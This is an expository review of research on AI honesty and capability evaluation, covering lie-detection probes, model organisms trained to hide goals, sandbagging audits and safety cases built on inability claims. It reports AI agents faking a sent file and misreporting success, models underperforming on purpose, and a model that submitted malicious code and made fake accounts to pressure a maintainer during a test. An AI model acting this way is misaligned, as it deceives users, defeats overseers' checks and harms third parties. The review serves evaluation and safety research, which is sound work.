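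Of the ten models in the main table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63.0%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5%. Another language model extracted the statements and beliefs from the answers, and the final labels matched hand-made ones in 86.4% of a sample of 150. Because about one label in seven didn't match, small differences between models are weak evidence that one lies less often than another.

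Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Part of the second correlation may come from the scoring. A model can count as lying only if it has a consistent belief, and larger models had consistent beliefs more often, so more of their answers could count as lies. Also, because the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, a model that evaded every pressure prompt would get a perfect score.

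Ren and colleagues define lying as including an intention to make somebody believe the false statement. They built this intention into their scenarios and did not test whether the model had it. A model that writes a false press statement on request may be following instructions, as a copywriter might, with no aim of its own to deceive, though it may still know that the statement is false. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether its answer had been true, in a way meant to remove the pressure, its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest.

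These results cover models from early 2025 and before. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on everyday tasks with simulated email, shopping and payment services. In one task, the model had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One model told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

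Zhang and colleagues compared each model's reports with the record of what it had seen and done. Among runs with a clear verdict, Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the user in 24.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12.7%, GPT-6 Astra in 1.7%, and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. These figures are not comparable with the MASK scores because the tasks and the definition of deception are different. A model that reports success after seeing an error message probably knows the report is false, but the runs averaged 16 turns, and a model could lose track of an early failure. Some of the misleading reports may therefore be performance errors.

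### The same denial from two models

Comparing statements with a record does not help when an honest model and a dishonest one say exactly the same thing. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) constructed such a case in *Telling FIBS* using model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. Two of these models denied having the same hidden goal. One did not have the goal, while the other had been trained to pursue it and deny having it.

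The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, which might have revealed the lie, and used a probe to tell the denials apart. They had trained the probe on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a knowing falsehood. Most of these falsehoods contradicted something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the researchers could label them from the text.

To score a denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and ran the model on two possible replies, "Yes." and "No." The score is the difference between the probe's outputs:

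$$c = f(\text{Yes}) - f(\text{No})$$

Here $f$ is close to 1 when the probe classifies a reply as a knowing falsehood. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes." and 0.2 to "No.", then $c$ is 0.7, which suggests that the denial was a lie. If it gives 0.3 and 0.8, then $c$ is −0.5, which suggests that the denial was honest. Subtracting cancels anything in the conversation that raises both outputs equally.

The probe separated the two models' denials with an AUC of 99.5%. At the chosen threshold, it flagged 94% of the lies and had a false-positive rate of 3%.

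The wording cannot explain this result, because it was the same for both models. But the two models were trained differently, which may have changed their hidden states in ways unrelated to lying. The probe was not trained to tell these two models apart, so it is unlikely, though not impossible, that it did so by accident.

Another of the organisms steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so if the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. If the prompt identifies the user as being on the free tier, it behaves like the original model. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. Both sets of denials came from the same model, so a difference in training cannot explain the contrast.

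Whether the model is lying when it tells a free user that it has no hidden goal depends on whether the claim covers only that user or other customers too. The model isn't steering that user, but it would steer an enterprise customer. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, an auditor posing as a free user would find no sign of lying, even though the model misleads other customers.

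The probe's AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight organisms, 81% and 83% for two that conceal what they assume about the user's gender, and 63% for one that underperforms on mathematics. The researchers also tried a score that needs no probe, which is the model's log probability of admitting that it had not been truthful minus its log probability of denying this. The median AUC was 91.3% for this score and 90.8% for the probe.

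In the typical case, the hidden states added little to what the output scores contained, much as with the model that always answered YES. The experiment is good evidence that the model held information about the lie, but an investigator might not have needed a probe to find it.

### Three criteria for belief

To call one of the two denials a lie, the researchers had to establish that the model believed otherwise. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement:

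1. The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool.
2. The model affirms the statement with high probability once the researchers remove a pressure or incentive to deny it, changing as little else as possible.
3. The model does well on training data that it could fit only by internalizing the statement as true.

None of these criteria involves hidden states. The evidence in a conversation shows what the model believes only if the model reads competently, and researchers learn that from its behaviour. The answers it gives without pressure are also behaviour, and MASK relies on essentially this kind of evidence. The third criterion combines training history with behaviour, because doing well on the training data means producing the right outputs.

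The AUC of 99.5% therefore measures how well the probe agrees with labels based on behaviour and training history. An auditor can still use the probe on a model whose training is secret, once researchers have checked it on models whose training they know. But any reason to doubt that the organisms held the beliefs in question is also a reason to doubt what the probe detects.

Each criterion can also go wrong. To apply the second, the researchers kept multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. When the model changed its answer, they treated the new one as contrary to its belief. But the hint was an answer key, which gives a model some reason to change its mind. The probe did very well here on most models, but the follow-up question was whether the model would have given the same answer without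 the key. The probe may therefore have detected the key's influence rather than the model's disbelief in its new answer.

The third criterion is in doubt for the model that underperforms on mathematics. It had the same kind of training as the others, yet the probe could hardly distinguish its false denials from its honest ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked, in which case the label was wrong and the probe was right. They cross-checked this with activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's hidden states. They also found that the probe's AUC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming.

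That last result is weaker than it looks. The example gives the model clear evidence of the behaviour, so it satisfies the first criterion. The result shows that the probe works after a reminder, but not what the model believed before. The reasoning also resembles the excuse that critics of the competence-performance distinction complained about. If we treat training as proof of the belief when the probe succeeds, but conclude that the belief was missing when the probe fails, no result can count against the probe. The evidence from the oracles matters because it doesn't come from the probe.

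Smith and colleagues warned in 2025 that labels for deception are hard to trust. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) explain in *Did you lie?* that a model that has learned to claim the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might produce the words as a reflex with no belief either way. Smith and colleagues also pointed out that a model told to play a role may sincerely adopt its character's beliefs. They proposed checking the model's written reasoning for a belief that contradicts its claim, but this works only while that reasoning is transparent.

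### Why earlier probes missed the same lies

Cooney and colleagues created seven of the eight model organisms that Hollinsworth and colleagues later used, and found that their own probes did badly on them. They had first surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore trained 13 new organisms of seven types and checked for belief in two ways.

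The first check used the models' reasoning. One model, for example, had learned to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked about the user's gender directly, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, then did so. The second check used tasks unlike those in training. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, the model chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". On such tasks, the models with a secret about gender acted on it 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with the other. Many of the tasks allowed a good answer that ignored the user's gender, so the models did not always need to act on the secret.

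Cooney and colleagues compared several lie detectors on these models and on ordinary models that had instructions to lie. They reported the AUC and the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. Chance is 0.5 for both. The figures are medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained liars |
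|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the liars' reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The selection of liars partly explains this score, because the researchers had kept only those whose reasoning revealed the belief.

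The probe on the statement itself had a balanced accuracy barely above chance, but its AUC was 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest statements more often than not. Much of its failure came from a badly placed threshold. The researchers had set the thresholds on ordinary conversations, and those thresholds did not work for the models trained to lie.

The fairest comparison with the later study is between AUCs, which rose from 0.75 for the better probes to a median of about 0.91. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more varied training data and a probe that reads several layers and tokens. They also kept only the lies that a monitor had detected in the model's reasoning, which may have left clearer cases. The larger probe is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since the models' own output scores did about as well as the probe.

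Cooney and colleagues identify a circularity that applies to both studies. To show that a model is lying, researchers need evidence of its real belief, and finding that evidence is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test a detector only on lying models whose real beliefs can be detected in at least one setting. The test would exclude a model that hid its belief in every setting, so an AUC of 99.5% doesn't show how well the probe would work on such a model.

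### Different lies and strict thresholds

Probes also differ in the kinds of lie they detect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on the hidden states of one model, Gemma 2 9B, by pairing the same factual statements with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probes differed in the facts, the wording of the instructions, the tokens they read and which of three layers they used. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked, and the layer for 2.7%.

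On ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, a probe with generic instructions had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721. The average rose to 0.797 when the researchers chose the best probe for each set from those with instructions describing particular kinds of deception. This figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the test results.

The generic probe did worst on questions from MASK about known facts. Its AUC of 0.374 means it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe whose instructions described dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. The hidden states did contain the information needed to tell honest answers from deceptive ones, since probes trained directly on each kind of answer scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

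Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organizations should match probes to the kind of deception that worries them instead of looking for a universal detector. This is sensible advice for simple probes with narrow training, but a general probe may still be possible. The broader training that Hollinsworth and colleagues used seems to have overcome some of the difficulty. Either way, a probe's success on one kind of lie is weak evidence that it will detect another.

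A high AUC can also hide a poor detection rate. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect false claims in the reports of their task-performing models. On 37 deceptive runs and 295 others, its AUC was 0.979. Its usefulness depended heavily on how many false alarms they allowed:

| False-positive rate per turn | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
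| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

AUC averages over every possible threshold. If a few honest turns score higher than most of the lies, the AUC barely changes, but a threshold high enough to avoid flagging those turns would also miss most of the lies. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, an honest run of 16 turns would set off at least one false alarm about 15% of the time if false alarms were independent, since $1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare lying is.

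These percentages are rough because there were only 37 deceptive runs. The hidden states also came from the wrong model, which is a more basic problem for claims about honesty. Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts of Gemini models through GLM-4.7-Flash and fitted the probe to GLM-4.7-Flash's hidden states. The probe shows that a reader of the transcript can detect a conflict between the report and the record, but it cannot show what the Gemini model that wrote the report believed.

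### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

Lie detectors would matter less if developers could train models to be honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that one natural way of doing this is not guaranteed to work. Their main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Some questions are about sunshine, which neither the reporter nor its developers can observe directly.

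An answer is truthful if it matches the actual weather. It is honest if it gives the value that the reporter considers most probable. If $Y$ is the thing asked about and $o$ is what the reporter observes, the answer $y$ is honest when

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\geq\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible } \hat{y}$$

where $\Pr_A$ is the probability according to the reporter's own beliefs. A reporter that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 and rain and fog 0.2 each is honest if it answers "sunshine", even if it turns out to be foggy.

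During training, an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. Suppose the evaluator assumes that warm, dry days are sunny, and that this happens to be right for every report used in training. Later there is a warm, dry day with thick cloud, which the reporter can work out from the measurements but the evaluator cannot. Two different reporters could have come out of the same training:

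| Day | Actual weather | Evaluator's guess | Honest reporter | Reporter that predicts the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: warm and dry | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny | Sunny |
| Training: cold and wet | Not sunny | Not sunny | Not sunny | Not sunny |
| Later: warm, dry and cloudy | Not sunny | Sunny | Not sunny | Sunny |

Both reporters earn full reward on every training day, so the reward doesn't favor either one. If nothing else in the training method does, training may produce the reporter that predicts the evaluator. On the cloudy day, that reporter answers "sunny" while believing otherwise, even though it was never rewarded for a false answer.

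The outcome is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the reporter can learn to predict. Honest answers then lose reward, and a reporter can get the maximum reward only by copying the mistakes.

Friedl and colleagues also find, more encouragingly, that when the evaluator can check the truth, rewarding true answers makes honesty the reporter's best strategy, because its best guess is the answer most likely to be right. The difficulty is getting the reporter to be honest on questions the evaluator can't check.

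The proof assumes an idealized reporter that always acts optimally for its goal, even when conditions change, shares all its concepts with the developers, and is never mistaken about what it observes. It also assumes that each question asks for the value of one variable. Dropping the assumption of shared concepts would probably make the problem harder, since it is unclear what would count as an honest answer about something the model does not represent.

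The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that training is indifferent between models that earn the same reward. Real training methods may favour one of them, for example because it is simpler. If they favoured the honest reporter, the theorem would not apply. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty under its assumptions, but it provides no estimate of how often training would produce a dishonest model.

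The theorem concerns training that depends only on behaviour, so it also doesn't show that probes would succeed where feedback on answers fails. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on a model's internal states to future work. A probe may face the same ambiguity, because the truth and the evaluator's guess agree on every training day in the table. A probe fitted to those days could have learned to detect either one. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, which learned the opinion of a character named Alice instead of the answer.

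Rewarding a model for satisfying a probe is also risky because the model might learn to change the signal the probe measures without becoming honest. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their liars to evade the detectors, but they call doing so an important next step.

### Attacking after calling the attack harmful

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish what a model believed, even with a full record of what it did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real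 people and organizations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

There are at least three possible explanations, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What the model should say when asked separately | What should happen if it learns that the target is real |
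|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: it believed the people were simulated | The attack would harm nobody | It should attack less |
| Performance error: it knew they were real but failed to use this knowledge during the task | The attack would harm real people | A reminder should make it attack less |
| Acting against its stated judgment | The attack would harm real people | It may attack just as often |

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and studied the model's actions, its reasoning and its answers to questions about the limits of the task. The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. While carrying out the task, it frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, which sounds like ignorance, but its justifications were invalid.

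Ignorance alone does not explain those cases. Either of the other two explanations could, since a model can answer a direct question correctly and still fail to apply the answer in the middle of a long task. Reminding the model during the task that its target is real would help to tell those two apart. If it kept attacking just as often, it would be less likely that the model had simply failed to use what it knew.

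Even that result would not be conclusive, because the model might treat the reminder as part of the simulation. Its answer to the direct question is also only another output. The model may have learned to call such attacks harmful without this much affecting what it does, or it may believe different things in different conversations.

The MASK method would treat the direct answer as the model's belief and its claim during the task that the people were simulated as a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues would not classify the claim that way, because their definition covers a model's response but not its reasoning. An invalid justification in the reasoning might be closer to self-deception in people, or to a habit of producing reasons for whatever the model is about to do.

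The fake accounts are a clearer case. The model had created them itself, and the evidence of this was in its context, so it had good reason to know they were fake, whatever it believed about the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An evaluator who simply accepted that reasoning would have attributed the whole incident to ignorance.

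## Judging a claim that a model cannot do something

One fair success is enough to show that a model can do a task. Failures do not show that it can't unless the testers made an adequate effort to get it to succeed, and it is hard to know when an effort was adequate. Evaluators still have to make claims about what a model cannot do, because developers rely on them when deciding which safeguards a new model needs.

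METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, faced this difficulty when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 (METR, 2026). The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model METR had tested before had solved. The tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. Its results also fitted the trend from earlier models. The judgment is reasonable, but METR inferred it from shorter tasks.

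### How much a failure can show

A success is fair if it didn't come from luck, a leaked answer or cheating. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Passing by cheating shows some ability, but not the one being tested.

A single failure shows very little. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls it an observation rather than a diagnosis, since the model may have stumbled once, the question may be ambiguous, or the scoring program may have misread the answer. Repeating the question deals with the stumble. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

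$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 straight failures, a tester can be fairly confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%, but only for the prompt and settings the tester used. Fifty failures with each of twenty prompts, some of which allow tools or long reasoning, may be better evidence that the model cannot do the task than 1,000 failures with one prompt.

### What a model would do if it tried

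Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that a model has a capability if, roughly, it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. On this account, a failure counts against the capability only if the model was trying.

We can usually tell whether people are trying, because they tell us, look as if they are concentrating, and try harder for a reward. What counts as trying is much less clear for a model. A tester might say that a model is trying if it responds to a clear request with the right kind of answer, but a model that fails on purpose could do that too. Written reasoning that works towards the right goal is better evidence, although it may not reflect what the model computes. A tester could also train the model briefly on the task so that it uses whatever ability it already has, but the training might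 teach it the ability instead.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Keith Lehrer objected to the view that people can do something if they would succeed by trying, because some people cannot bring themselves to try. Someone with a severe phobia of spiders would pick one up if she tried, so this view implies that she can, yet we would normally say she can't. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests is in a similar position, since it might succeed if it attempted them.

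For an evaluator of dangerous abilities, the conditional account still gives the better verdict, because somebody may find a way around the refusals.

### Finding the step that fails

A model that fails at a task may lack the capacity for it, may have the capacity but be hindered by something incidental, such as an awkward answer format, or may be underperforming deliberately. Fixing the test helps to distinguish the first two explanations. A low score from a probe of the model's hidden states adds some evidence that the capacity is missing.

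*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, describes a more systematic check. It divides a task into steps and gives the model the results of the earlier ones. Suppose a model has to say which of two bars in a chart is taller, and by how much. It must read both heights before it can compare them. The tester measures success in three conditions, with no heights supplied, with the correct heights, and with false ones. In each condition the model's capability is

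$$\text{Cap}(X; a) = P\big(X = 1 \mid do(A = a)\big)$$

where $X = 1$ means success and $a$ is the condition that the tester has set. If success rises from 40% to 90% when the model receives the correct heights, it can compare numbers and its trouble lies mainly in reading the chart. If success stays at 40%, the comparison itself is probably beyond it. False heights show whether the model relies on what it has been given or checks the picture.

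This replaces the vague claim that the model can't understand charts with a claim about a particular step. But the method assumes that the model uses the help it receives. A model that was failing on purpose could score 40% in every condition and appear to lack the capacity.

### A poor result as a competent act

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is neither a lack of competence nor a performance error of the usual kind. The model can do the task, and nothing interferes with that competence the way limited memory interferes when people process nested clauses.

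Suppose a student wants to fail a true-or-false test and gets all 20 questions wrong. Guessing would produce that result about once in a million tests, so the student almost certainly knows the material. The student needed that knowledge to get the intended score, so the result is a failure only if it is judged as an attempt to answer correctly.

Yetman makes a similar point about representations. A visitor who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost as reliably as one who holds it correctly will find the way, but both are using the map. Yetman concludes that an account of representation should require reliable behaviour of some kind, whether or not it is successful.

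On Harding and Sharadin's account, a sandbagging model isn't trying to do the task, so its failures don't show whether it can. Fixing the test doesn't solve this problem, since such a model can fail a clear question as easily as a confusing one.

Some of these models may not be underperforming deliberately. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that careless training could also produce a model that performs below its ability, for example when a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability but only suppresses it. A low score from such a model would be just as misleading, even if the model had no aim.

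### Recovering what a model conceals

Researchers who study concealed abilities need models whose abilities they know. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made some by "password-locking", training a model to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a certain password. The password doesn't help with the task, so a higher score with it shows that the model already had the ability. They found that training a locked model on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. Training on one locked task often unlocked others too.

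Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, set a harder problem, in which auditors did not know which models were locked. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other three performed normally but had odd, harmless habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team then had 160 working hours to identify the underperformers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and applying probes. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and accusing all three normal models.

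The auditors then had another 80 hours, during which they could also train the models. This time they found the underperformer they had missed, but they judged only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Training worked much better for recovering abilities than for identifying sandbagging models. Training on one correct demonstration of a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. A single worked answer is far too little to teach a model a whole subject, so the improvement is strong evidence that the model already had the ability. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models, perhaps because it clarified something as simple as the expected answer format. An improvement therefore shows that the first score was too low, but not why, and someone who only wants to know what a model can do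 may not need the reason.

These results also show a weakness in how *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates hidden abilities from missing ones. It calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (changing the hidden states) can bring it out, and absent if the model has to acquire it through training. Prompts did not reliably bring out the abilities of the locked models, but one training example did. A tester who applied only the first half of the definition might have called these abilities absent. The amount of training needed to bring out an ability is a better guide to whether it was hidden, especially if the same example does not improve a comparable model known to lack the ability.

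The training had to use the right task. Demonstrations of tasks on which the models were already doing their best did not restore performance on the others, and neither did training meant to stop the models from refusing requests. This can be consistent with the 2024 result, because the training tasks in that study were themselves locked. The finding means that testers must know which ability to look for and have a correct example of it. In the AISI experiment, a stronger model supplied the examples. For a task that no person or available model can do, testers may have no example to use.

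Hidden-state methods gave more mixed results. Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the underperforming models across many tests, and Taylor and colleagues judged them significantly more effective than methods that used only outputs. But the probes also raised false alarms about the ordinary models, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them. Hollinsworth and colleagues later built a lie probe, which was least accurate on the model trained to underperform at mathematics.

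Another approach would be to probe for the right answers instead of for deception. This might reveal concealed knowledge when the answers are short, but it is less promising for a long program, which a model works out over thousands of tokens. A locked model might also produce a poor answer without computing the good one. The probe would then find nothing, even though the model could do the task.

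The experiment's limits make its encouraging results less certain than its discouraging ones. Both underperforming models came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and all the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that a locked model's abilities may be easier to recover than those of a model that underperforms because of its own goals. On the other hand, a model that reasons in writing about its plan might be easier to catch. When METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, it relied partly on the model's written reasoning and partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how far the results could be trusted.

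Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* (November 2026) that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, underperforms on safety research tasks. A model could underperform on one kind of task because it is concealing its ability, misunderstands the tasks, or had little training in the subject. If one demonstration closed the gap, lack of training would be an unlikely explanation, but the other two would still be possible.

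### How reliable a model must be

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires a model to succeed reliably but sets no minimum success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on a model's chance of solving a problem. Below a tiny value $\epsilon$, success is practically impossible, and above a larger value $\delta$, the model can solve the problem dependably. Between the two, the model sometimes solves the problem but cannot be counted on to do so again.

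*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

Suppose the variants are as hard as the originals. A model that gets 97% right on a typical try can fail every time on at most 3% of the questions, but it is not consistently right on 14%. It therefore sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on at least 11% of the questions, so a simple lack of ability does not explain most of the 14%. The questions were built from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the rate of inconsistency would probably be lower on easy questions in general.

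METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, uses a looser standard. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimated it by timing skilled people and fitting a curve of this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

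For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, as The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Take $h$ as 16 hours and suppose that $\beta$ is 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration:

| Success rate required | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | about 3 hours |
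| 95% | about half an hour |
| 99% | about 5 minutes |

All four rows describe the same model. Depending on the success rate required, you could correctly say that it can do two days' work or that it can't be trusted with half an hour's. The last row is the least certain, because if one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program, no model can reach 99%.

The right standard depends on what happens after a failure. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. An attacker who can retry freely and recognize a success is therefore close to having the ability. Even a model that succeeds 95% of the time may be useless to a company that has nobody to check the work, because it has only an 8% chance of getting through 50 attempts without a mistake. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should check whether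 the model ever succeeds, unless a failed attempt would raise an alarm.

### When a safety case depends on inability

Much of the argument that the most advanced models are safe to use now depends on claims about what they can't do. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk assessment of its own models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company had raised its rating of the risk that a model would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during tests.

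Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's outside view in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but required no redactions.

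This argument is appealing because a model needs both the ability and the inclination to cause a catastrophe. If evaluators can rule out the ability, they don't have to determine the model's beliefs or inclinations, which is much harder. But the two questions are not fully separate, because a model with harmful aims might have a reason to do badly on the tests.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose an evaluator gives a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that a model without the ability would certainly fail the test. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

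$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.2 \times f}{0.2 \times f + 0.8}$$

where $f$ is the chance that an able model fails. If only accidents could make it fail, and these happen 5% of the time, the answer is about 1%. Now add a 30% chance that an able model would fail on purpose. Then $f$ is about 0.34 and the answer rises to about 8%. Nearly nine-tenths of that remaining 8% consists of cases in which the model is concealing the ability, which are the cases the evaluator most needs to exclude.

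Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", but lists as a limitation the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than the company believes. The claim that a model can't hide things is a claim about inability, so it needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Training on correct demonstrations is the best candidate so far for providing that evidence, within the limits that Taylor and colleagues describe.

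Even a sound claim that a model cannot do something can quickly go out of date. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the limited capabilities of the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and found them doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and a model tested in July would have successors with more than twice its time horizon by the end of November.

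A dispute over another part of Anthropic's report shows how hard it is to tell when a limit has been passed. The company had set an early warning threshold at AI progress twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed up the research. In August it said, with less confidence than before, that its models had not reached this threshold. METR saw extensive private data and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than its observations of current models.

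## Deciding which evidence prevails when the two conflict

Behavioural and hidden-state evidence conflict when a probe finds the right answer in the hidden states of a model that keeps getting the question wrong, or when it fails to find that answer in a model that keeps getting the question right.

Neither kind of evidence is always correct when the two conflict. Villuri and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model judge 1,200 logical conclusions, and it judged 93.2% of them correctly. A probe on its hidden states was correct on 95.0% overall and on 63.4% of those the model got wrong. These figures imply that the two disagreed about 82 times, and that the probe was right in 52 of those cases and the model in the other 30.

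### The case for relying on behaviour

An evaluator who can learn everything relevant by questioning a model does not need to look inside it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this claim for forecasts of what a model will do.

Their evaluator wants to predict a model's yes-or-no output $Y$ on a new input $X$. The evaluator already has $D$, a record of earlier questions and answers, and $V$, the model's explanation of its answers. An interpretability tool, which examines the model's internal computations, would add its own output $W$. If $\text{Acc}^{\star}$ is the best accuracy that any method of prediction could achieve from $X$ and the evidence in brackets, then

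$$0 \;\le\; \text{Acc}^{\star}(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^{\star}(D,V) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $I$ is how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the model's next answer for someone who already has all the other evidence. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), the tool can improve the best forecast by at most ten percentage points. If questioning the model has already revealed everything in the tool's output that bears on the answer, $I$ is zero and the tool cannot improve the best forecast.

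The zero case is close to a truism, since learning the same thing twice does not help. But Zhong and colleagues point out that many tests of internal methods never check how well simply questioning the model would have worked. The proposition also concerns an ideal forecaster. A real forecaster may overlook something in a long record that a tool makes obvious, so the tool could still be useful.

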